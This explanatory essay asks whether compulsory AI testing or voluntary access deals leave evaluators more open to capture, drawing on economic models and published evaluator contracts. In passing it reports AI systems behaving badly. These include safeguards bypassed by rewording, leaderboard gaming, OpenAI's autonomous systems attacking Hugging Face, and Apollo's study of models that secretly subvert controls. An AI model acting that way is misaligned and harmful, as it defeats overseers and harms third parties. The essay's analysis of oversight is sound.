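# Whether compulsory AI testing reduces or increases capture compared with voluntary access deals

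## Voluntary access, compulsory testing and what capture means

Companies that develop advanced AI models often let outsiders examine them to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the company's safety claims are true. Some of these testers are government bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI, and originally the US AI Safety Institute). Others are private evaluators, both for-profit and non-profit. Testers who get more access than ordinary customers usually get it through a voluntary access deal, which the developer may decline to renew or widen. The alternative is compulsory testing, in which the law requires a developer to undergo testing or auditing and penalises refusal. Nobody has yet directly compared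 the two for AI to see which leaves testers more independent.

Suppose a tester finds, a week before a model's release, that a simple rewording of a request gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write working attack code. The developer wants to release the model. The tester can publish the finding in full, publish a milder version, or report it only privately. Under a voluntary deal, the developer also decides whether this tester will see the next model, and both sides know it. Under a compulsory regime, the tester gets access to the next model whatever it publishes. But the developer will have had a strong reason, years earlier, to persuade legislators to leave this kind of test out of the law, let developers pick their own testers, or ensure that a bad result has no effect on the release date.

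### What a tester needs from a developer

A tester can learn something from the public product but depends on the developer for the rest, because the leading companies keep their models and safety records in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a serious audit would take. At the least, a tester has to be able to send the model large numbers of queries. Stronger conclusions require access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and to the activity inside the model as it runs, or permission to train it further. The tester also needs a version without guardrails, because testing only the guarded model measures how well it refuses and shows little about what it could do if the refusals fail. The necessary records include incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, and accounts of how the company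 used its computing power, which can reveal an undisclosed training run. Finally, the tester needs company staff to interview, and they must answer questions quickly enough for the answers to be useful before the release date.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, so they stand to benefit from a long list. The list is still hard to dispute, because a developer runs many models at once, including earlier checkpoints, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A tester can find no problems with the flagship model without knowing that the developer also runs a riskier system.

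Voluntary access can be deep, possibly deeper than a company would allow if it were doing the legal minimum. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, and according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), companies sometimes supplied versions with the guardrails turned down. But the company can end voluntary access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Evaluators typically worked under confidential one-off contracts and relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

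Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. A tester has full authority over these resources only if no provider can withdraw them at will. Across twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, testers who controlled the design but not the resources never reached more than partial independence. This result is partly built into the measure, because the independence score depends in part on whether a tester can probe a system adversarially without risking its access. The distinction still identifies a gap in voluntary deals, since a tester can have complete freedom over its methods while the provider remains free to withdraw access.

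### What counts as capture

Capture is the steering of an overseer's rules, findings or actions towards the interests of the firms it oversees and away from the public's. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 model, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. Later writers also described firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced, and AI specialists mostly fear something like this. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society, whose main worries were weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others.

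Scholars disagree on how broadly to define capture. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a developer's correction of a factual error in a government tester's draft counts as capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is much narrower. It requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intend this and bring it about. Wei and colleagues' definition falls between these two. It requires an outcome that harms the public interest and a channel of industry influence that produced it, so a law that is weak because its drafters were careless does not count.

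Intent is a poor criterion for deciding whether an AI tester has been captured. A tester that knows its access depends on a developer's goodwill may soften a finding unprompted, and the developer then benefits without having done anything. A definition that covers steering, whether deliberate or not, would count this as capture, but Carpenter and Moss's wording would not.

The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, proposes inferring it from statutes. On this account, capture happens when special interests have shaped policy to suit the industry rather than the intent of the law, and it ranges from weak to strong. This works for a compulsory regime, which has a statute, but a voluntary deal has only a contract, often a secret one. Anyone who compares the two is likely to find more documented capture under the compulsory regime simply because it has a published standard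 to measure against.

### Four routes to capture

Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms by which industry gets its way, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27. Birhane's team also found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they don't claim to have measured how much capture there is, and a count of news reports is unlikely to include cases where a tester quietly drops a paragraph. Four routes to capture matter most for testers.

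The access threat is the prospect, stated or not, that a developer will cut a tester's access after an unwelcome finding. It usually leads to softening, which means weakening, delaying, narrowing or withholding a finding to avoid displeasing the developer. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on people who depend on industry resources to avoid findings that might cost them future access. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of a published evaluation can rarely tell whether a finding has been softened. A legal duty to give access could remove most or all of this threat, but a reluctant company can still answer slowly, send its least informed engineer and read the statute narrowly.

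Payment by the tested firm is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, both with very high uncertainty. They want fees that do not depend on the result, but they concede that this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to please the developer. Other fields often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers. Compulsory testing does not by itself solve this problem. If the law makes every developer buy an audit and lets it choose the auditor, more money is at stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes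 an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, which could make auditors less financially dependent on developers whether testing is voluntary or compulsory.

Compulsory testing does encourage rule lobbying, in which developers try to shape the scope, thresholds, testers or consequences in testing rules, or to prevent such rules. Developers have more to gain from weakening a rule when it is binding. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators are also badly placed to resist lobbying where technology moves fast, the industry knows far more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but acknowledges that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. That answers Stigler's argument that companies seek regulation to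 limit competition, but not the concern that they will lobby for weaker tests.

Voluntary deals are also open to capture. Lobbying to prevent a law is still lobbying over rules, and SecureWorld notes that companies that take part in voluntary testing help decide what counts as a safe model. Fifteen of the 17 people interviewed by Wei and colleagues raised agenda-setting, which includes the power to set default standards and measurements. Companies therefore already have reason to influence the rules under voluntary deals, and compulsory testing gives them more.

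Compulsory testing does not address capture that comes from shared staff or a shared outlook. Wei and colleagues distinguish the revolving door, in which people move between companies and government, from cultural capture, in which officials lean towards the views of people in their own circle or people they look up to. AI testing relies on a small pool of experts, many of whom hold shares in the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditing and AI companies, but they accept that long periods might be too restrictive for so small a field. A law that required many more audits would probably worsen the shortage of experts, at least for a while.

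Pressure from politicians is a different way for a tester to lose independence. It can make the tester harsher on a company that is out of favour as easily as gentler on the whole industry. According to SecureWorld, one CAISI director lost the job after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. But firms can also use politicians to influence a tester. Critics in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the centre could mute its findings in deference to the technology industry now that its staff report informally to the White House.

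### Five choices inside "compulsory"

"Compulsory" covers five separate questions: whether a developer must give access, who picks the tester, who pays, who controls publication, and whether a bad result can delay a release. A law can settle some of these and leave the rest to the developer.

The routes to capture that remain open depend on how the rules on access, choice of tester and publication are combined. If developers must allow testing but can choose the tester, a tester still risks losing access, because the company can hire a more lenient one next year. If access is guaranteed but the developer controls publication, the findings may never reach anyone besides the developer and the tester. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the public gets a redacted report, the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator get the full one, and the company can correct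 factual errors at a set point.

If a bad result can't delay a release, the developer can ignore it, and so can tolerate a candid tester. The power to delay makes results harder to ignore, but because any finding may then cost the company weeks of sales, it also gives the company more reason to fight over the scope of the test, the choice of tester and the wording of the conclusion.

An episode in June 2026 shows how a government can use a power to stop a model without a system of compulsory testing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, and the company concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that security researchers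 at Amazon, which builds its own models, had reportedly found a way round the guardrails, and that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. No federal rule required Anthropic to submit the models for testing, the government had no standard procedure for checking Amazon's claim, and Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specifics.

Rasser calls it "the very definition of capture" when unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes. Opponents of a statutory review agency predict that industry would capture it, but Rasser replies that the present arrangement is already more exposed to capture than a well-designed agency would be. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the label goes too far, because there has been only one such case and Rasser grants that the technical details, and whether any third party validated them, remain unclear. Still,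 a government that can halt a model but has no settled way of checking a claim has to rely on whoever makes one, and in June that was another developer.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and United Kingdom governments rely on voluntary deals. By May, every major US frontier developer had one with CAISI, according to SecureWorld. UK AISI works under similar agreements, while the planned British AI bill is delayed, as Birhane and colleagues note. President Biden's order of October 2023 did impose testing and reporting duties, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers would begin submitting their results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 provides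 for classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a pre-release review window (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), but disclaims any authority to require licences or preclearance (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the text, metrics or start date. Some American states go further. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). An Illinois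 law will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and empowers the European Commission to evaluate models itself. China's interim measures of 2023 require security assessments of generative AI services that can sway public opinion.

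## What economic models of capture predict

Economists have built formal models of capture since the 1970s, mostly to study truckers, utilities, credit raters and polluters. None of the standard models deals with AI, or with whether testers are more honest when their access is guaranteed than when they can lose it. But together they cover most of the bargains an AI developer could strike with legislators over the rules and with testers over the findings.

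### What firms want from the state

Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, the state has a power that firms lack, the power to coerce, and an industry can use it to get subsidies, keep out rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought firms would usually prefer barriers to entry over cash, because newcomers would soon share any subsidy. He accepted that some rules only burden the industry, but thought them exceptional. The article became the founding text on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

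Stigler's best evidence comes from the details of old trucking laws. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound payload if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, he found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were better. The equivalent in an AI testing law might be a size threshold set just above a company's next model, or a list of risks that leaves out the one its product is known to have.

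Firms tend to win contests over regulation because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while consumers are many and poorly informed. ProMarket recounts that Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson. Frontier AI fits this description well, because it has only a handful of leading developers and the harm from a missed danger would fall on everyone else.

Even so, firms rarely get everything they want. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalised Stigler's argument. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains that regulators in this model seek political support from groups with competing interests and choose the policy that wins them the most support. Each further favour to an industry provokes more opposition, which the industry must spend more to quiet. Developers could probably get a few awkward tests dropped from a law without spending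 much, but an attempt to gut the law would bring out opponents who had ignored the details.

Peltzman later acknowledged that a rule can do good on balance and still hurt competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective more easily than small ones, and many small banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised the cost of compliance. An AI audit costing $1 million would be a trivial expense for a leading developer but could be a serious one for a start-up.

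A result like that can occur without capture, though. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about a product over time, under varying political pressure, and has to decide when it knows enough to approve it. Larger firms can have an advantage in this model even though no producer has captured the agency. Similarly, an AI tester who has examined four of a developer's models might reasonably need less time with the fifth than with a newcomer's first. If the established developer got its result in two weeks and the newcomer in two months, an outsider could infer very little about capture from that difference alone.

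### Paying for silence

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, separate the agency that investigates a firm from the Congress that sets policy. The firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on the agency's report. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can hide evidence and report that it found nothing, and Congress can't tell whether that report is true. The firm therefore wants to buy the agency's silence only when the evidence would hurt it.

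The agency reports honestly if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here Φ is what the firm would lose if the evidence came out. The agency receives s₁ for handing over evidence and s₀ for reporting that it has none. λ is the waste in paying someone off, because the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar. If a finding would cost the firm $10 million and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $2, the agency has to be at least $5 million better off for handing over the evidence than for reporting that it has none.

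Cash bribes are uncommon, and Laffont and Tirole list subtler inducements: the hope of a job in the industry, personal friendships, a firm's restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and campaign money for politicians with influence over it. Access to unreleased AI models could work in the same way, and much more efficiently. Laffont and Tirole assume that a dollar of benefit costs the firm more than a dollar, but a developer can keep a tester's access open for some computing power and a few engineers' time, while the tester's whole research programme may depend on it. If a dollar of benefit cost only ten cents, the developer could afford to offer up to $100 million worth of access to hide that $10 million finding. No tester's access is likely to be worth that much, so the strength of the inducement depends on how much the tester values the access and hardly at all on the developer's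 budget. A legal right of access removes this inducement, although the jobs, friendships and campaign money remain.

Laffont and Tirole propose rewarding the agency for evidence and reducing the firm's stake in the agency's report. Both remedies are hard to apply to AI testing. Rewarding serious findings is safe if testers can't make them up, as with a working attack on a model, which others can reproduce. But it is much easier to exaggerate a judgement that a model would help a novice build a weapon. Reducing the developer's stake would mean giving up the power to delay a release, which makes a bad result hard to ignore.

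In their model no bribes change hands, because Congress designs the rules so that bribery doesn't pay. The harm from capture is that these rules are less demanding of the firm than they would otherwise be. An investigator who looked for suppressed AI test reports and found none could therefore miss most of the harm.

Laffont and Tirole assume a Congress that wants only the public good, which they call an oversimplification, and they say their model can't explain rules on the scope of regulation. This gap matters most for the comparison here, because developers would lobby over scope. The model therefore covers softening, but Stigler and Peltzman are better guides to lobbying over rules.

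Capture can also develop over repeated dealings. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) study a firm and a policymaker who deal with each other repeatedly, and an agency that gathers the information and whose staff may later work in the industry. Barring staff from moving to the industry deters capture but has drawbacks, including the loss of attractive careers for skilled regulators. De Chiara and Schwarz favour a conditional restriction on later employment, which might suit AI testing better than a blanket cooling-off period.

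### Shopping for a tester

A developer who can choose among testers can go to another tester instead of silencing a critical one. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a company that needs a credit rating for an investment it wants to sell. The rating agency posts a fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating. The company can then pay to have the rating published or, if it dislikes the rating, decline and try another agency. Some investors understand that companies can do this, but trusting investors take published ratings at face value.

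Under these conditions a second agency often makes things worse. Two ratings could in principle tell investors more than one, but they also give the seller two chances at a flattering rating. Bolton and colleagues find that a market with one agency is more efficient than a market with two over a broad range of cases. This can happen even when raters are honest. Suppose each AI tester has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. A developer who can publish the best report it receives has a 36% chance of a clean report with two testers and a 49% chance with three.

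Agencies in the model also have a reason to inflate ratings. They do so more for repeat and large customers, and in boom times, when more investors are trusting and a failure is less likely to expose them. The main restraint is the damage to an agency's reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults. That restraint may be weaker for AI testers. A default is easy to observe, but when somebody misuses an AI model after a clean report, it can be hard to establish whether the tester should have caught the problem.

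Bolton and colleagues recommend that the seller pay before it sees the rating, and that every rating become public. Early payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but leaves the seller free to shop around, which is why they want compulsory disclosure as well. They also recommend oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to invest in accuracy. The three main agencies accepted upfront fees in an agreement with New York's attorney general, so such reforms don't always need a statute. But an AI tester who insisted on full disclosure under a voluntary deal could lose the work to one who didn't, whereas a compulsory regime could impose the condition on everyone.

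### A simulation of a captured evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an AI evaluator depends on developers' money. The simulated market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Either fixed rules or large language models make the strategic decisions of the developers, funders and regulator. Each round, the evaluator scores the developers' models on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, and publishes a leaderboard.

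Dave and colleagues simulated capture by making the evaluator a business that kept fees from developers and could also raise money from funders. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and have only the best score count. Those who paid also got advance information about how new benchmarks weighted different skills. Some developers received an allowance from a parent company to spend on submissions, while two received nothing. In one real precedent, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

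Dave and colleagues compared captured and normal markets in two pairs of runs with language models and in 30 runs with fixed rules. In both language-model pairs, capture widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction, by 0.011 and 0.008. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. They attribute the gain to Apex's ability to fill extra leaderboard slots. Market concentration, measured on an index from 0 to 1, fell by 0.029 on average with language models but rose by 0.041 with fixed rules. Two pairs of runs are too few to establish the fall, and the rise could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20).

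Several features of the set-up made a wider gap between scores and satisfaction almost inevitable. The advance information moved a paying developer's beliefs 70% of the way towards the true scoring weights, and the researchers chose that figure so that the effect would stand out from random variation. They also removed the simulation's usual three-round reporting delay, which left the most room for score inflation. Finally, the best of several noisy scores is higher than the average one even if the model is no better. For ten attempts, the paper's formula puts the expected gain at about 2.1 standard deviations, though the exact figure for normally distributed scores is closer to 1.5.

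Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to investigate, and the results support little more than that. Their simulated evaluator has no reputation to protect, no competitors and no access to lose. The simulation is therefore relevant to payment and early access to test information, which could corrupt testing under either regime, but it reveals little about the threat of losing access.

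### Deals struck under threat of a law

Environmental economists have looked more closely at why firms agree to voluntary deals. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter negotiating with a regulator when both know that a law may follow if they fail to agree. With a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists. How much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely the law is.

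Roughly the same reasoning applies to access. If a testing law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the developer should accept a voluntary deal that costs up to $30 million. If the chance falls to 5%, the limit falls to $5 million. When there are several developers, each may give testers almost nothing and hope that its rivals' openness persuades legislators that no law is needed. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can prevent an agreement.

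Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given, but firms can change it. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, add an earlier stage in which the firm cleans up a little on its own initiative. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed, which weakens the threat and gets the firm an easier deal. In their main model, this early effort leaves society worse off if a negotiated deal follows and better off if the regulator can only legislate. An AI developer that publishes its own modest safety framework may be improving its bargaining position in the same way, though this may not be its only motive, since firms also act voluntarily to please customers, staff and investors.

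This literature offers a respectable case for voluntary deals. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and green groups. It still concludes that a beneficial agreement always emerges and is more efficient than the legal quota. A deal is certain to deliver something, whereas a bill may fail, and in Fleckinger and Glachant's version a deal also saves the cost of the legislative fight.

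These conclusions apply only partly to AI. The environmental models cover deals in which a polluter promises to cut emissions, and they mostly assume that the cut happens. In a voluntary access deal, an AI developer promises to let outsiders examine its systems, so whether the public benefits depends on what those outsiders then feel free to publish, which the environmental models leave out.

### A worked comparison

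The hypothetical example below combines the access threat and lobbying over rules in one calculation. All its numbers are invented.

A tester has a harsh finding. Publishing it brings the tester a benefit b now, perhaps in reputation or funding. With probability q, the developer responds by ending the tester's access for good. Access is worth v per period, and the tester values each period at a fraction d of the one before it. The future access at risk is therefore worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The tester publishes if

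b > q · d · v / (1 − d)

With v = 10 and d = 0.8, future access is worth 40. If the chance of losing it, q, is 25%, the benefit b must exceed 10. Compulsory access sets q to zero, so any positive benefit is enough.

The threshold is the same for a tester who expects a harsh finding in every period. Access is worth less to such a tester because they may well lose it later anyway, but each further publication brings another b, and the two effects cancel exactly. Patience matters much more, since raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 10 to 22.5. An institute that exists to test frontier models is in this respect easier to silence than an academic who might change subject next year, because it gives more weight to future access.

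A tester can publish only what it has been able to examine, so the share of serious problems that reaches the public is

share testers may examine × share they publish

Suppose a voluntary deal lets testers examine 90% of serious problems, and the benefit of publishing a finding is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. Half the findings then exceed the threshold of 10, so the public learns of 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the problems.

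Suppose that a compulsory regime covers only 60% of serious problems, because a statute has to name what it covers. Suppose also that testers publish 90% of what they find and withhold the rest because of pressures that remain even when access is guaranteed, such as the hope of a job. The public then learns of 54% of serious problems (0.6 × 0.9), which is more than under the voluntary deal. If lobbying cuts coverage to 40%, the public learns of 36% (0.4 × 0.9), which is less than under the voluntary deal.

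The break-even coverage c solves c × 0.9 = 0.45, so c = 0.5. On these numbers, compulsory testing informs the public better if the law covers more than half of serious problems.

Nobody has measured any of the inputs. Measuring coverage would require counting all the serious problems in a set of models, including those no tester has found, and measuring the share published would require counting the findings that testers dropped or watered down. Comparing renewals after harsh and mild reports might give an estimate of q, but there are few testers, and developers can decline to renew for many reasons. The values that testers place on access and on publication are also guesses.

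### Changing the assumptions

Small, plausible changes reverse the ranking, as the table shows. The figures in brackets apply if lobbying has cut the law's coverage to 40%.

| Assumption | Voluntary | Compulsory | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.36) | 0.50 |
| Expulsion is costly for developers, so q falls to 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.54 (0.36) | 0.80 |
| Voluntary deals cover 60% of problems, not 90% | 0.30 | 0.54 (0.36) | 0.33 |
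| Developers choose their compulsory auditors, who publish 70% | 0.45 | 0.42 (0.28) | 0.64 |

The original example assumes that a developer faces no consequences for expelling a tester. In practice, if a well-known institute published a harsh report and was then left out of testing the next model, journalists and customers might suspect that the developer had excluded it because of the report. If the risk of such suspicion cut q to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 4, testers would publish 80% of their findings, and voluntary access would do better than even the law as it stood before lobbying.

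The damage to a developer's reputation may be smaller than this, because the developer can avoid an open break by offering a shorter testing window or an older version of the model, and few outsiders would notice. A low number of expulsions wouldn't show that the threat is weak either, since developers have no need to expel testers who already soften their reports for fear of losing access. The formula depends on the tester's own estimate of q, and a tester who never publishes anything harsh never finds out whether that estimate is right.

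The figure of 90% for voluntary coverage is generous. Developers decide what to show, and if Segerson and Miceli are right, they show less when a law is unlikely. They also have reason to lobby against a law. Lobbying therefore hurts both regimes. Before legislators start writing a law, it weakens the threat that leads developers to give more access voluntarily, and once they are writing one, it narrows the law. A comparison that counts only the lobbying over compulsory rules is biased towards voluntary deals.

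The example also treats all serious problems alike. Developers would presumably lobby hardest against the tests most likely to embarrass them, and testers who feared losing access would soften the most damaging findings. Both regimes would therefore lose more of the worst problems than the averages suggest, and there is no obvious way to tell which would lose more.

The assumption that matters most may be that a law replaces voluntary access. A law could instead set a minimum, with voluntary deals continuing on top of it. Suppose lobbying leaves a law that covers 40% of serious problems, while voluntary deals cover a further 50%. The public then learns of 36% of serious problems through the law and 25% through the deals. The total, 61%, is more than either regime delivers alone in the original example. Developers might well cut back voluntary access once they had met their legal duty. But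 in this example the public would learn less than under the original voluntary regime only if the deals covered less than a further 18% of serious problems, which would mean developers had withdrawn nearly two-thirds of the remaining voluntary access.

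## The terms of AI access agreements

Nobody has measured how much AI testers soften their findings. Their contracts are easier to study because several developers and testers have published some of the terms, which show who has the power to change a finding. The most important terms determine who chooses the questions, how long access lasts, who reviews the text before publication, what the reviewers may remove, and who can end the arrangement.

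### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints passages from the company's agreements with outside testers. One passage allows a tester to publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing.

The definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date, everything such a model produces, and anything the tester makes or discovers by using it. Another passage adds all of the tester's work product and the terms of the contract, so a tester who signed that version couldn't freely disclose those terms to readers.

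Suppose a tester finds in March that an unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks, and OpenAI releases the model in April. The finding is confidential until the release because the model is, and even after the release the tester needs written approval for the text. The public therefore can't learn of the finding in time to object to the release unless OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI decides to use the model only internally, there is no release to loosen the restriction. A third passage, which seems to come from a separate agreement for researchers, is less restrictive. Under it, most information stops being confidential after two years, and the duty of confidentiality doesn't cover non-commercial results from publicly available models.

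OpenAI says it reviews texts to protect confidential information, including its intellectual property, and to check factual accuracy. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons for some kind of review, but none of them requires a power to approve the whole text. Security and trade secrets justify a delay or a redaction, and accuracy justifies a chance to comment. A delay can be needed because a report that explains exactly how to get past a safeguard gives attackers instructions they can use until the developer fixes the flaw. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September 2026 accordingly include time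 to fix findings before publication.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. The hope of repeat business could still influence assessors.

Developers also publish testers' findings themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said it reports their findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so a system card is weak evidence of what a tester would have chosen to publish.

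The timing of access also limited testers. OpenAI told the institute that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often examined only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then some of the worst risks may already have arisen, because developers use models internally long before they release them.

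### One recorded edit

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has left a rare public record of a developer's review changing a tester's text. In October 2025 it published an assessment of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had retrained it for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. METR reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post before publication.

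OpenAI also decided which questions the review would cover. It would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, proposed further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered recommendations on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

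METR made 17 recommendations, classed six as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six. In the other, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats it as a serious danger. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them.

METR discloses the edit in a footnote. Its discussion of OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so, and states that it made no other material edit and that its conclusions and takeaways did not change.

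There is little reason to doubt this, since anyone can still read the criticism. But the edit affected the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully met, and it removed evidence of how OpenAI's account had changed between drafts. Even a review limited to confidentiality can make a conclusion harder to check without changing it.

Outsiders know about this edit only because METR disclosed it. A review clause in a contract doesn't show whether the developer ever used it. If a tester left a sentence out of its first draft because it expected the developer to object, neither a contract nor a footnote would record the omission.

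### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers disappointed with how OpenAI followed up on the promise.

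**Apollo Research** is a safety lab that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions build on Apollo's research, so the lab appears to have had real influence over the scope.

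Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's summary of the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI will usually be able to cite a legitimate reason for a redaction.

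Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions may therefore protect it better. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency can sell its silence because Congress can't tell hidden evidence from no evidence. If Apollo tells readers that OpenAI has removed the evidence for a conclusion, they know that the evidence existed. They still can't detect anything Apollo itself chooses to leave out.

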